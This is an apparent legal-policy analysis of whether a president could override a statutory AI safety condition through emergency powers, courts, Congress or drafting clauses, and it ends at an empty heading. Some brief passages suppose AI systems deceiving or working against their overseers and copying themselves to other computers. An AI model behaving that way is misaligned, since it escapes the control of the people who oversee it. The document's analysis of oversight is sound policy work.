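In the rulings of 2025 and 2026, judges were more willing to reject the president's reading of a statute than his account of the facts.

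Two disputes about the National Guard involved a law that lets the president call up the Guard if, among other things, the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". In California, a trial judge found that this condition was not met. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in June 2025, holding that the president's assessment deserved a high degree of deference, according to the Cato Institute, which opposes such deference.

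The Justice Department argued that courts could not review the decision to send troops to Chicago, but an appeals court kept the deployment blocked, as the Washington Examiner's *Presidential emergency powers a looming issue at the Supreme Court* reports. The Supreme Court left the block in place that December. It read "regular forces" as probably meaning the military, not civilian officers, so it did not have to decide how bad the disorder in Chicago was.

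The tariff ruling and the Campbell power-plant ruling also depended on what a statute meant. Neither settles how far judges must accept the president's claim that an emergency exists. Ilya Somin, a lawyer for some of the businesses that challenged the tariffs, calls this a crucial issue the Supreme Court left unresolved (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In litigation over the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which allows detention and deportation during an invasion, the government has argued that courts owe the president broad deference whenever he asserts that an invasion exists, according to the Cato Institute's *The Supreme Court Spurns a Presidential Power Grab*.

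Judges sometimes doubt the government's factual claims, especially when officials have revealed another motive. In December 2025 the Interior Department stopped work on five offshore wind projects, citing national security and classified information. The developer of one pointed to the administration's long record of hostility to wind power. McPherson reports that judges blocked the order for all five projects. She cautions that few courts have ruled on such claims of pretext, and that a challenger normally needs strong evidence of bad faith before a judge will look beyond the government's record.

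If the president claimed that the DPA permits training after a failed evaluation, the dispute would be about what the DPA means, and a challenger who reached court would have a good chance of winning. If the president instead used a waiver and found that a rival was three months from a breakthrough, the dispute would be about facts, most of them secret. The challenger's chances would then be poor, unless the president had publicly called evaluations a nuisance.

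### What a court can order

Even a challenger with a strong legal case may not get a court order stopping the government. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups had won an injunction limiting the Navy's use of sonar, which can injure whales, in training exercises off California. President George W. Bush exempted the exercises from one of the laws involved. The Supreme Court then lifted the two restrictions the Navy contested, reasoning that the public interest in realistic naval training outweighed any irreparable injury the whales were likely to suffer.

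The government would cite *Winter* to defend an AI training run. The challenger could answer that an unsafe system endangers people as well as wildlife, and that Congress already weighed speed against safety when it wrote condition 1. The second argument is stronger because it does not require a judge to estimate how dangerous the system is.

*Trump v. CASA*, the 2025 ruling that restricted nationwide injunctions, should matter less. It stops judges from giving relief to people who are not parties to the case, but an order that halts a training run for one plaintiff halts it for everyone.

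### How long cases take

The table gives the time from several executive actions to the first ruling against them, and what happened next.

| Action | Time to first ruling against it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | 3 weeks | An appeals court suspended the ruling, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court decided 5 weeks later |
| Stop-work order on the Revolution Wind project, August 2025 | 1 month | Construction resumed |
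| National Guard in Chicago, October 2025 | 5 days | The block on deployment survived two appeals |
| Pentagon and White House measures against Anthropic, February 2026 | 4 weeks | One designation remained in force because a different court had to hear that case |
| Emergency tariffs, from February 2025 | 4 months | The government kept collecting them until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 |
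| Order to keep the Campbell coal plant open, May 2025 | Nearly 16 months | The order had expired a year earlier |

The fast rulings came after the government acted openly against a state or company that objected at once. When the government grants companies a favour, they have no reason to sue, and challenges by outsiders take longer. President Trump exempted 40 sterilisation plants from air-pollution rules on 17 July 2025, but environmental groups did not sue until January 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *CleanAIRE N.C. v. Trump*. In a similar case about coal plants, the judge paused the proceedings for six months, according to the Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*.

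Training a large model from scratch usually takes several weeks to several months. Further training of an existing model, which condition 1 mainly restricts, can take much less. A challenger who sued on the first day might get a temporary order in time, but one who learned of the run a month after it began might not. A late ruling would still have some value, because condition 1 would also forbid deployment of the finished system. But it could not undo the training, and the project would already hold a more capable system that someone could steal or misuse.

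### How Congress lost its veto

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let majorities in both houses of Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. By that reasoning, this way of ending an emergency was unconstitutional.

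In 1985 Congress replaced the original procedure with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Under the original law a majority of each house could end an emergency, but now the president needs only one-third of one house to keep it. Congress lost more than the sponsor, Senator Charles Mathias, suggested. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), Mathias, who had helped write the original procedure, argued that Congress could express its view fully by either means and that a disagreement with the president would produce the same impasse.

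The NEA gives a committee 15 days to report one of these resolutions and the full chamber three more days to vote on it. The other chamber then repeats the process. If each step takes the full time, Congress needs 36 days, plus any time needed to settle differences between the chambers and respond to a veto.

Either house can escape the timetable by changing its own rules, and both parties have done so. House Democrats suspended the procedure in 2021 to protect the COVID-19 emergency, which President Biden had continued. In March 2025 House Republicans adopted a resolution under which days stopped counting toward the deadline for a vote on the tariff emergencies, so the deadline never arrived (Reason, 2026).

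The NEA also directs Congress to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end, but the Congressional Research Service found that Congress has treated this as optional.

### The record of votes

By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and only one had become law. Biden signed that one in April 2023, ending the COVID-19 emergency a month before he had planned to.

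The 2019 border emergency is a better test because the president resisted. Trump declared it on 15 February. The House voted 245–182 to end it on 26 February, and the Senate agreed by 59–41 on 14 March. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. On 26 March the House voted 248–181 to override him, well short of two-thirds. Although Congress moved quickly, its attempt failed 39 days after the declaration. Both houses passed another resolution that September, which Trump also vetoed, and the Senate's 53–36 vote to override him fell short of two-thirds.

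In 2025 the Senate voted several times to end emergencies behind Trump's tariffs, starting in April with a 51–48 vote on the Canada emergency. It rejected a resolution to end the energy emergency 47–51, according to PolicySoup's *A joint resolution terminating the national emergency declared with respect to energy*. The House blocked tariff votes until the end of January 2026. An attempt to renew the block failed 214–217, with three Republicans joining the Democrats, Common Dreams reports.

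The next day, 11 February, the House voted 219–211 to end the emergency on Canada, more than a year after Trump declared it. The Associated Press (2026) called the vote a "largely symbolic rebuke". The resolution went to the Senate Finance Committee, and CongressDocket's *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025* lists no later action. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs nine days after the House vote.

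Votes on war have been just as close. On 24 September 2026 the Senate rejected, 49–50, a resolution to limit Trump's war powers in Iran, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). Because it was a concurrent resolution, its legal force would have been doubtful under *Chadha* even if it had passed.

### Bills that would make emergencies lapse

Reformers want to reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to continue it. The *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Chip Roy and Democrat Steve Cohen, would end some new emergencies after 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving them. Congress would also have to approve each power the president wanted to use, and could reject some. Renewals would need a vote every year. If Congress did not approve an emergency, the president could not declare another over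 the same circumstances for the rest of their term.

The bill would let a simple majority in either house end an emergency by refusing to approve it, and the president could not veto that refusal. But it would leave the old procedure in place for emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, which are most of them. It would not affect rated orders under the DPA, which need no declaration. The president could also use an emergency power without Congress's approval for the first 30 days, or longer if an attack prevented Congress from meeting.

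A House committee approved an earlier version of the ARTICLE ONE Act in September 2024, according to Steve Cohen's office's *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026). A Senate committee approved Senator Rand Paul's similar REPUBLIC Act the same year, but neither became law. The House referred the new version to three committees on 20 August 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 10132*. Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and reformers will have to introduce a new bill. A president could veto either bill.

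### Thirty days in a classified project

Suppose the project is classified, its newest system has failed an evaluation, and the president issues a secret order overruling the inspector's halt. Training will finish in 30 days.

The inspector knows about the breach but may be unable to sue. The example statute lets the inspector order a halt but not enforce it in court, and judges are reluctant to settle disputes between two parts of the executive branch. The president could also dismiss the inspector, lawfully or not. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. Eight sued. In September a judge ruled that he had broken the law, but refused to reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

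A supplier is the most likely plaintiff if the order also requires it to remove safeguards. It would know about the order immediately, and Anthropic's case suggests it could win a preliminary injunction in about four weeks. But a supplier that welcomed the order would stay silent, and one that only rented out computers might not know the system had failed its evaluation.

Project staff could take a complaint to Congress, but the official channel is slow. Under the procedure for intelligence employees, an inspector general has 14 days to assess an urgent complaint, and the head of the agency has seven more to forward it to the intelligence committees. An official used this procedure on 12 August 2019 to report President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The Justice Department advised that the agency need not forward the complaint, and the committees received it 44 days after the official filed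 it. The government would have a similar reason to withhold a complaint about an AI training run if the run didn't count as an intelligence activity, and it might not.

Few members of Congress would otherwise learn of the override. The Pentagon must report its most secret programmes to the defence committees, but it may tell only the chairs and senior minority members about some of them. Those reports cover a programme's existence and cost, and the example statute does not require anyone to report an overruled halt.

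A member who found out could question officials in a closed hearing, delay the president's nominees or try to attach a funding ban to a must-pass bill. A resolution to end an emergency would be useless if the president had relied on the DPA or the Constitution, because there would be no emergency to end. Individual members generally cannot sue over a breach of the law, as the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997). A federal appeals court let the full House sue over the border-wall money in 2020, but the Supreme Court later vacated that ruling.

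The quickest option for a member of Congress would be to disclose the breach during a debate or hearing. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say there. Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. A member who did the same could lose access to classified information or be expelled by their colleagues. Disclosure would not stop the training by itself, but it would give a potential plaintiff the information needed to sue.

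## Whether a safety condition should allow an emergency exception

The example statute has no emergency exception. A president who wanted to keep training after a failed evaluation would have to rely on another law, claim constitutional authority or ignore condition 1. Congress could instead write an exception into the condition and set its terms. Legal scholars debated emergency powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, mostly over the detention of suspects, and many of their arguments also apply to AI.

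### Reasons for an exception

Waiting can be more dangerous than using a system that has failed its evaluation. Suppose attackers are hacking into hospitals and power companies, and the project's newest system could find and repair the flaws they exploit, but it failed its evaluation because it gives useful advice on biological weapons. That fault would matter a great deal in a public product, but much less if a few dozen vetted engineers used the system for a month on a closed network. Condition 1 forbids both uses. Officials could make a similar case for an exception if a rival advanced and they expected it to use its lead to attack or coerce the United States.

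A safety condition with no emergency exception may also fail to hold. Gross (2003) argues in *Chaos and Rules* that governments facing a catastrophe do whatever they think necessary, even where the law forbids it absolutely. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, criticises Poland's constitution on similar grounds. The constitution lets the president declare an emergency for up to 90 days and extend it once, for up to 60 more, with the approval of the lower house. The emergency must then end even if the danger has not, and Ackerman calls this gap between law and reality "an invitation to lawlessness". Officials who break a law also have a reason to hide what they did, whereas an exception can require them to report it.

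Gross adds that general rules assume a normal state of affairs, and that nobody can list in advance every way it might break down. For example, an attack might destroy the laboratory that runs the evaluations, and then no system could pass them.

### Reasons against an exception

A government would probably set up a state AI project because it feared a rival. The project would then normally be under pressure from the rival's progress, and Congress would have written condition 1 to resist that pressure. An exception for it could apply on almost any day. The Cato Institute similarly argues that words such as "invasion" and "rebellion" no longer limit anything if officials can apply them in normal times.

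Officials are also likely to overstate what an exception gains. If fixing the system and repeating the evaluation would take six weeks, skipping both saves six weeks, which may not decide the race. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a six-week delay raises the chance of losing by 2 percentage points, and that continuing with the failed system raises the chance of a disaster by 1 point. Continuing is then worthwhile only if losing the race would be more than half as bad as the disaster. If the delay raises the chance of losing by only 0.2 points, losing would have to be more than five times as bad. Nobody can measure these probabilities well, and the people who wanted to continue would probably make the estimates.

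Governments have often been too ready to decide that an emergency exists or is continuing. Article 16 of the French constitution lets the president decide both questions. Charles de Gaulle invoked it in 1961 against an attempted military revolt in Algeria and kept it in force for months after the revolt had failed. Ackerman considers the initial use justified. Gross describes how Israeli governments came to use emergency orders to end strikes, even when nothing was urgent, because issuing an order was easier than negotiating. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, recommends that courts stop deferring when they have reason to believe that officials have invented or grossly exaggerated an emergency. In an AI race, secrecy would make it hard to show that officials had done so.

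Harm from an unsafe system may also be permanent. Ackerman's plan for responding to terrorism accepts that the police will detain innocent people, because the government can release them and pay them compensation. A project cannot recall a model that someone has stolen or that has copied itself to other computers. Losing to a hostile rival could be permanent too, so this argument does not by itself rule out an emergency exception.

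Some emergency workers follow strict rules because time is short. Stephen Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, describes two nurses preparing a transfusion for his daughter, who was in a coma. One read the blood type from the bag and the other from her chart, then they swapped and did it again. They took the time to do this because people under pressure make avoidable and fatal mistakes.

An obvious objection is that national emergencies vary more than transfusions do. Holmes replies that people still freeze, fixate on one danger and miss another, and are slow to admit mistakes, even when the threat is new. A government fixated on a rival could easily miss a fault in its own system. But the nurses' check takes perhaps a minute and an evaluation may take weeks, so the analogy supports a short test prepared in advance better than a long one.

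The case for an emergency exception is much stronger in an attack than in a race with a rival. Outsiders can often see that an attack has happened, and officials can limit the system to defending against it and switch it off afterwards. A rival's progress is mostly secret and has no clear end, and the project keeps the more capable system that further training produces.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

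Ackerman would let the executive act alone only until the legislature can vote, a week if it is sitting and at most two weeks if it is not. The emergency then lapses unless the legislature approves it, and each renewal needs a larger majority until the threshold reaches 80%. The table applies his thresholds to a Congress in which every member votes.

| Stage | Length | Share needed | House votes (of 435) | Senate votes (of 100) |
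|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | 1–2 weeks | None | None | None |
| First approval | 2–3 months | Simple majority | 218 | 51, or 50 and the vice president |
| First renewal | 2 months | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| Second renewal | 2 months | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| Later renewals | 2 months each | 80% | 348 | 80 |

The first 80% vote would come six to eight months after the start. From then on, 21 senators or 88 representatives could end the emergency. Ackerman would also give the opposition a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents, so that members know what they are voting on.

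South Africa has a simpler version. A simple majority can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and then extend it for up to three months. Every later extension needs a 60% majority. Ackerman points out that a dominant party might reach 60% alone. The African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats (66.5%) in the 1999 election.

The first vote could still be an obstacle in the United States. In 2019, both houses of Congress passed a resolution to end President Trump's border emergency. If members had opposed it in the same numbers at a first vote, the emergency would have failed then.

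Requiring larger majorities as an emergency continues suits detention, which does more harm the longer it lasts, better than it suits training. If the project began a 30-day run on the first day of an emergency, Congress would vote on day 7, with about a quarter of the run complete. If a simple majority approved, the run would finish before the president needed a larger majority. A shorter run could finish before Congress voted. To protect condition 1, the first vote would have to require the largest majority, but that would make the exception hardest to use just after an attack.

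Ackerman also limits his plan to actual terrorist attacks. He rejects a "clear and present danger" as a trigger because security services always report serious threats, so leaders could always cite a secret document. A rival's progress in AI would never qualify under this plan. But the plan does not cover wars or threats to the state's survival, and Ackerman concedes that sweeping powers may be a plausible response to threats to the state's survival. A president would surely describe losing an AI race as such a threat.

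Ackerman's supermajority thresholds might not be constitutional in an AI law. He thinks courts are generally right to be sceptical when one Congress imposes supermajorities on later ones. He defends his by arguing that the Constitution allows Congress to suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, only in exceptional cases. Condition 1 has no similar constitutional basis. A later Congress could also repeal the whole scheme by a simple majority, though he expects that to be politically difficult.

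A critique in The New York Review of Books points out that Ackerman's plan would not stop officials from using other legal authorities. Condition 1 would have the same problem, since a president who lost the vote could turn to the DPA. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objects that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy, because if panic makes politicians pass bad laws after an attack, it could also make them abandon the voting rules.

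### Breaking the rule openly

Gross would keep the prohibition absolute. In an extreme case officials may break it for the public good, but they must disclose what they did and why, and the public or the legislature then decides whether to approve. Officials who do not win approval may face dismissal, lawsuits or prosecution. Gross argues that because officials cannot be sure of approval, they will break the law only when the stakes are very high. Leaving the exception out of the law also prevents it from being gradually widened.

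One of his examples is *Little v. Barreme*. After the Supreme Court held Captain George Little liable for seizing a ship on unlawful orders, Congress repaid him from the Treasury in 1807 without declaring the seizure lawful.

Under Gross's model, the director of the AI project would resume training, announce that the system had failed its evaluation and ask Congress for protection from the consequences. It is hard to imagine a director doing this in a classified project. President Bush hid the warrantless surveillance programme and, once it was exposed, defended it as lawful. The model would work better for an act that is hard to hide, such as using a system that had failed its evaluation to defend hospitals during a public attack.

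Gross's approach also requires officials to fear personal consequences for breaking the law. The example statute sets no penalty for breaking condition 1, the president can pardon federal crimes, and the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts. Gross concedes that when officials lose constitutional claims for damages, the government almost always pays.

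People also tend to judge a gamble by its result. If the director took a 10% risk of disaster and nothing went wrong, Congress would probably approve, and the next director would feel freer to do the same. If the disaster happened, punishing the director would not undo it. Ackerman worries more broadly that officials who treat breaking the law during a panic as a virtue will stir up more panic and keep ruling that way.

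### Deference to the executive

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, reject two common reasons for restraining the executive in a crisis. One is the ratchet theory, which holds that powers granted in a crisis never fully go away. The other is that frightened people support excessive measures. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they argue that both theories have serious conceptual and empirical faults, and that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism. In a reply to a critic, Posner and Vermeule (2004) add that the public may support security measures because it has reassessed the harms involved. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they conclude that judges should uphold emergency measures that have any rational basis.

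The Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference* gives a reason to doubt that governments weigh costs so well. Almost three years after the 9/11 Commission reported, many of its security proposals were still pending in Congress.

Posner and Vermeule's reasoning would support a broad presidential waiver of condition 1 that courts seldom questioned. The usual argument for deference is that the executive has the best information and can act fastest. Speed matters for AI too, but the point about information is weaker, because a president who continues after a failed evaluation is overriding some of the best information the government has about the system.

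A ratchet, in which emergency measures outlast the emergency, is also easier to explain for AI than for legal powers. A legislature can repeal an emergency statute, but a project that has trained a more capable system is unlikely to give it up when the crisis ends. However, deference to officials is in one respect easier to defend for AI than in detention cases, because officials who order an unsafe training run share the danger with everyone else. That gives them some reason to be careful, whereas officials who detain suspects seldom risk detention themselves.

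### Evidence from emergency constitutions

About nine in ten of the world's constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. Their paper *Emergencies* (2022) scores constitutions by how much extra power they give the executive in an emergency, and compares how countries fared after natural disasters, allowing for the severity of each disaster. Countries that gave the executive more emergency power had more deaths. Basic rights suffered more where governments could declare an emergency more easily. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the result on deaths, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

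The study is a good reason not to assume that a freer executive handles a crisis better, but it is only indirect evidence about condition 1. Badly run countries may both write strong emergency powers and manage disasters poorly, which would produce a similar pattern. Natural disasters are also public and usually short, unlike an AI race. And Bjørnskov and Voigt studied constitutions, whereas an exception to condition 1 would be a narrow clause in a statute. The finding about easy declarations is probably the most applicable, because officials can be tempted to misuse a power that is easy to invoke in any kind of crisis.

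### The size of the lead

Writers on government AI projects disagree about whether a race is worth winning, which affects how much a country could gain from an emergency exception. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence. He wants the United States to stay ahead partly for safety. He argues that a lead of a year or two would let it slow down and fix problems, while a lead of a month or two would leave little room to do so.

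In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that an AI race would defeat its own purpose because it would increase the risks of great-power war, loss of control over AI and damage to democracy. On that view, an emergency exception that speeds up the race makes the country less safe even if its project wins.

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a choice similar to the one that would follow a failed evaluation. An American company finds evidence that its newest system is working against it, while China is only about two months behind. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to continue. In one ending they continue and AI eventually kills almost everyone, while in the other they slow down and keep control.

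None of these three works proposes a legal rule for suspending a safety requirement. But Aschenbrenner's reasoning implies that officials would ask for an exception mainly when their lead was short, which is also when they would have the least time to find and correct a fault. Supporters of an exception could reply that delay would also do the most harm then. Which side is right would depend partly on why the system failed the requirement. Giving advice on biological weapons is a manageable fault if only a few vetted engineers use the system on a closed network, but a system that deceives its overseers may be dangerous even there.

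## Drafting clauses that survive an emergency

Congress could answer in advance many of the arguments for an override by adding clauses to the example statute or to the emergency laws. The sample wording below is invented.

### A non-waiver clause

> No law gives anyone the power to waive, suspend or modify a safety condition. This includes the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the National Emergencies Act, Public Law 85-804 and any law that a declaration of emergency activates.

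This clause addresses displacement by naming the Defense Production Act. A supplier that received a rated order for a model without monitoring could cite the clause, and a court would not have to guess which law Congress meant to prevail.

A clause that applies despite "any other law" would not be enough alone. The military construction power applies "without regard to any other provision of law", so a court would have to decide which provision prevails. But if the clause only listed specific statutes, someone could argue that Congress meant to leave out the rest. Naming the National Emergencies Act would also achieve little unless the clause covered the statutes that an emergency declaration activates.

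Statutory references can go out of date. Davidson's proposed rewrite of the DPA would renumber section 707, the immunity provision, as section 307. A court would probably overlook an obsolete section number, but IEEPA's reference to repealed export laws shows that outdated references can cause confusion. The clause should therefore cover each act "as amended or renumbered".

A non-waiver clause does not stop officials from changing what the condition requires. An agency with the power in Davidson's text to waive or revise "relevant" regulations might delete the evaluation that the system had failed. The Congressional Research Service points out that the House bill does not define "relevant". Congress could list every test in the statute, but the list would soon be obsolete. A better solution is a statutory minimum that agencies may add to but not reduce.

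### An exclusivity clause

> A federal body may train a frontier system further, or deploy it, only as this Act provides. Another law authorises such training or deployment only if that law refers to this section.

Officials who cannot waive a requirement may claim separate authority for the same activity. The Bush administration did this when it treated the 2001 authorisation to use force as permission for surveillance outside the 1978 law. An exclusivity clause blocks that argument if it limits which statutes count as permission. A 1971 law without such a limit bars the detention of citizens "except pursuant to an Act of Congress". In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, four justices found that the 2001 authorisation was such an act, although it does not mention detention.

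Officials also find powers in laws that do not mention them. For example, section 303 of the DPA does not expressly authorise the government to buy shares. But in July 2025, the rare-earths company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, and the company's filings cited section 303, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The clause's strength depends on its definitions. For example, if "train" does not include adjusting a copy of the system, the project can adjust a copy without breaching the clause.

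### A carve-out in the emergency statute

> Nothing in this Act authorises the President to require, permit or pay for a departure from a safety condition.

Congress would put this sentence in the DPA, IEEPA and Public Law 85-804, not in the AI law. Placing it there keeps the subject outside the emergency power, so a court has no conflict between statutes to resolve. Even a contracting officer who had never read the AI law would also find the limit in the act they were using. A carve-out of this kind, IEEPA's for information, stopped the first TikTok ban before it took effect. In the DPA, the best place would be section 104, which already contains carve-outs and never expires.

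Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 shows how ministers could override a safety law that has no clause protecting it in an emergency. Part 2 of the act lets them make emergency regulations containing anything that an act of Parliament could contain, including provisions to "disapply or modify an enactment". The limits are in Section 23. Regulations may not impose military service, ban strikes or create offences that carry more than three months in prison, and they may not amend the Human Rights Act 1998 or Part 2 itself.

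The protection for Part 2 secures all the other limits. Without it, ministers could use their first regulation to delete the rest of section 23. They could also delete the rules that regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament, unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. (Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones lapse.)

Section 23 protects two acts, and neither is an AI law. If Parliament enacted condition 1, ministers could disapply it in an emergency once they were satisfied that this was appropriate and proportionate. To prevent that, Parliament would have to amend section 23 to protect the AI law too.

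A carve-out in one emergency law also gives officials a reason to use another. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government did not use the 2004 act. It imposed lockdowns in England under a public health act of 1984 and used an urgent procedure to bring 86 sets of rules into effect before Parliament had approved them, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021). Moosavian and colleagues conclude in a survey of Britain's pandemic laws that the 2004 act was the most suitable of the emergency codes and the least used. In the United States, a carve-out in the DPA would not limit the wartime power to seize a plant, so Congress would have to repeat the carve-out in the law that grants that power.

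### Canada's version and the rulings on its use

Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) has a shorter list. Under section 4, the act gives the cabinet no power to alter the act itself, or to detain citizens or permanent residents because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability. The ban on such detention reflects the internment of Japanese Canadians during the Second World War. Like section 23, section 4 does not protect safety laws in general.

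The litigation over the act's first use has instead focused on its definition of an emergency. On 14 February 2022 the government declared a public order emergency in response to border blockades and a convoy of protesters in Ottawa. It banned some assemblies, ordered banks to freeze accounts and ended the emergency nine days later. The act requires the cabinet to believe "on reasonable grounds" that an emergency exists, and defines a national emergency as one that "cannot be effectively dealt with under any other law of Canada".

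A trial judge ruled in January 2024 that the government had not met the act's requirements. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling on 16 January 2026 (*2026 FCA 6*). It held that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed or that existing laws could not resolve the situation. It also found breaches of free expression and of the right against unreasonable searches.

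The government has accused the lower courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The Supreme Court agreed on 22 October to hear the appeal. Filings will continue until May 2027, and the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists no hearing date.

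Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) observes that courts in common-law countries have usually deferred to declarations of emergency by reflex. The Canadian wording probably made such deference harder. "Reasonable grounds" and a last-resort test give judges standards to apply, whereas the only test under the DPA is what the president "deems" necessary or appropriate. An AI waiver should copy both Canadian tests. But they did not make review fast in Canada, where the first ruling came almost two years after a nine-day emergency.

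### A limit on immunity

> No immunity under the Defense Production Act or any other law, and no promise of indemnity under Public Law 85-804, covers a breach of a safety condition. No one may penalise a person for refusing an order to breach one.

Section 707 of the DPA leaves a supplier little financial reason to resist an order to remove a safeguard. Together, the two sentences of this clause make refusing such an order safer than obeying it. The first restores the financial reason to refuse. The second is needed for fairness, because without it the supplier could face prosecution for refusing and ruinous claims for obeying.

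A supplier might still accept the risk for a large enough contract, particularly if it thought victims of a classified system would never learn what had harmed them. The president can pardon a criminal breach, though a pardon does not cancel a private claim for damages. Congress can also grant immunity afterwards, as it did for the telephone companies in 2008.

### A narrow waiver

> The Secretary of Homeland Security may permit one use of one system that has not passed an evaluation, for up to 14 days, if the Secretary finds in writing, on reasonable grounds, that an attack on the United States is under way, that this use would reduce the harm, and that no system that has passed would serve. The permission begins when the Secretary sends Congress the finding and the evaluation results, and it lapses automatically. The Secretary may not renew it for the same attack or use it to waive any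 part of this section.

This clause weakens the argument that Congress left the country defenceless. It also makes other exceptions harder to infer, since Congress has written one and set its limits. The ban on waiving the section itself follows the British model. The waiver does not cover further training, whose results would outlast the attack.

The named official should not run the project, but this precaution may fail if the official's post is vacant. In 2009 Congress told the president to appoint an executive director for the committee that coordinates the DPA. No president did so, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Congress later dropped the requirement. If the homeland security post were vacant, the president might fill it temporarily with someone willing to sign, so the clause should require an official whom the Senate has confirmed for that post.

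The finding could also become a formality. The Congressional Research Service found that presidents have regularly used the emergency waiver in section 303 of the DPA, and that President Trump invoked it in each of a series of energy determinations in April 2026. Requiring an attack makes the AI waiver harder to use in a race, but hostile states probe American networks constantly, and a secretary could call almost any intrusion an attack. It would help to define an attack as one that causes serious physical damage or the loss of an essential service.

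The European Union's AI Act contains a waiver with a similar structure. Certain high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the act's requirements, before they go on the market. Under the act's Article 46, *Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, a national authority may allow a specific system onto the market for a limited period while the assessment continues. It needs "exceptional reasons", such as public security or the protection of life, and must conclude that the system meets the act's substantive requirements, so the waiver postpones only the procedure. In urgent cases, police and civil protection bodies may use a system before applying for permission, but they must stop and discard the results if the authority refuses. Condition 1 could likewise require testing to continue during a waiver.

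A state AI project might never need Article 46, because the AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the words of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. A system that a civilian agency also used would fall outside the exclusion. But national security, which the act excludes, can be hard to separate from public security, which it covers, as Vogiatzoglou (2024) discusses in *The AI Act National Security Exception*. An American law with the same exclusion would leave most of a defence project free of conditions from the start.

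### A trigger held by Congress

> A federal body may further train a system that has failed an evaluation only if Congress passes a joint resolution naming the system. A declaration of war or an authorisation to use force is not such a resolution.

This clause makes clear that the president cannot act alone, and it can set a timetable for a quick vote. It does not give Congress a new power, because Congress can always change a law by passing another. A joint resolution also satisfies *Chadha*. The Atomic Energy Act and the DPA's ban on price controls already contain triggers of this kind.

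The trigger could fail if Congress approved "any system the President designates" in advance. Members might also have to vote on a classified system without seeing its evaluation results, so the clause should require the inspector to send those results to every member before the vote. Congress could not approve any system if an attack kept it from meeting, but the 14-day waiver would still cover defensive use.

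### A right to sue

> A supplier to the project, or a person who works on it, may sue to stop a breach of a safety condition. The activity in dispute must stop when the suit begins. Three judges must decide within ten days whether it may resume, and may examine secret evidence in private.

Telling courts to hurry would not be enough. Congress told the courts to expedite challenges to its 2002 campaign finance law, and the Supreme Court still took until December 2003, about 21 months after enactment, to decide the main case. The automatic halt matters more than the deadline. Federal procurement law has a similar halt. When a losing bidder protests promptly to the Government Accountability Office, work on the contract normally stops for up to 100 days. But the agency can continue if it finds "urgent and compelling circumstances", and copying that exception into the AI clause would defeat it.

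Congress cannot give everyone the right to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury even if a statute creates the claim. Canadian courts are more flexible and let two civil liberties groups challenge the 2022 emergency in the public interest. In the United States, an engineer who works beside an untested system has a weaker case for being allowed to sue than a supplier under orders, but a stronger one than the general public. A judge might still find the danger to the engineer speculative.

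Secrecy is another weak point. *FBI v. Fazaga* suggests that Congress must refer clearly to the state secrets privilege to displace it, and the government would argue that the privilege rests partly on the Constitution. The choice of court could also matter, because Davidson's text would send every civil challenge to a DPA action to the D.C. Circuit, which upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. As an appeals court, it is also poorly equipped to hear witnesses. The AI law should state that its own procedure applies even if the government relies on the DPA to justify a breach.

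### What wording cannot prevent

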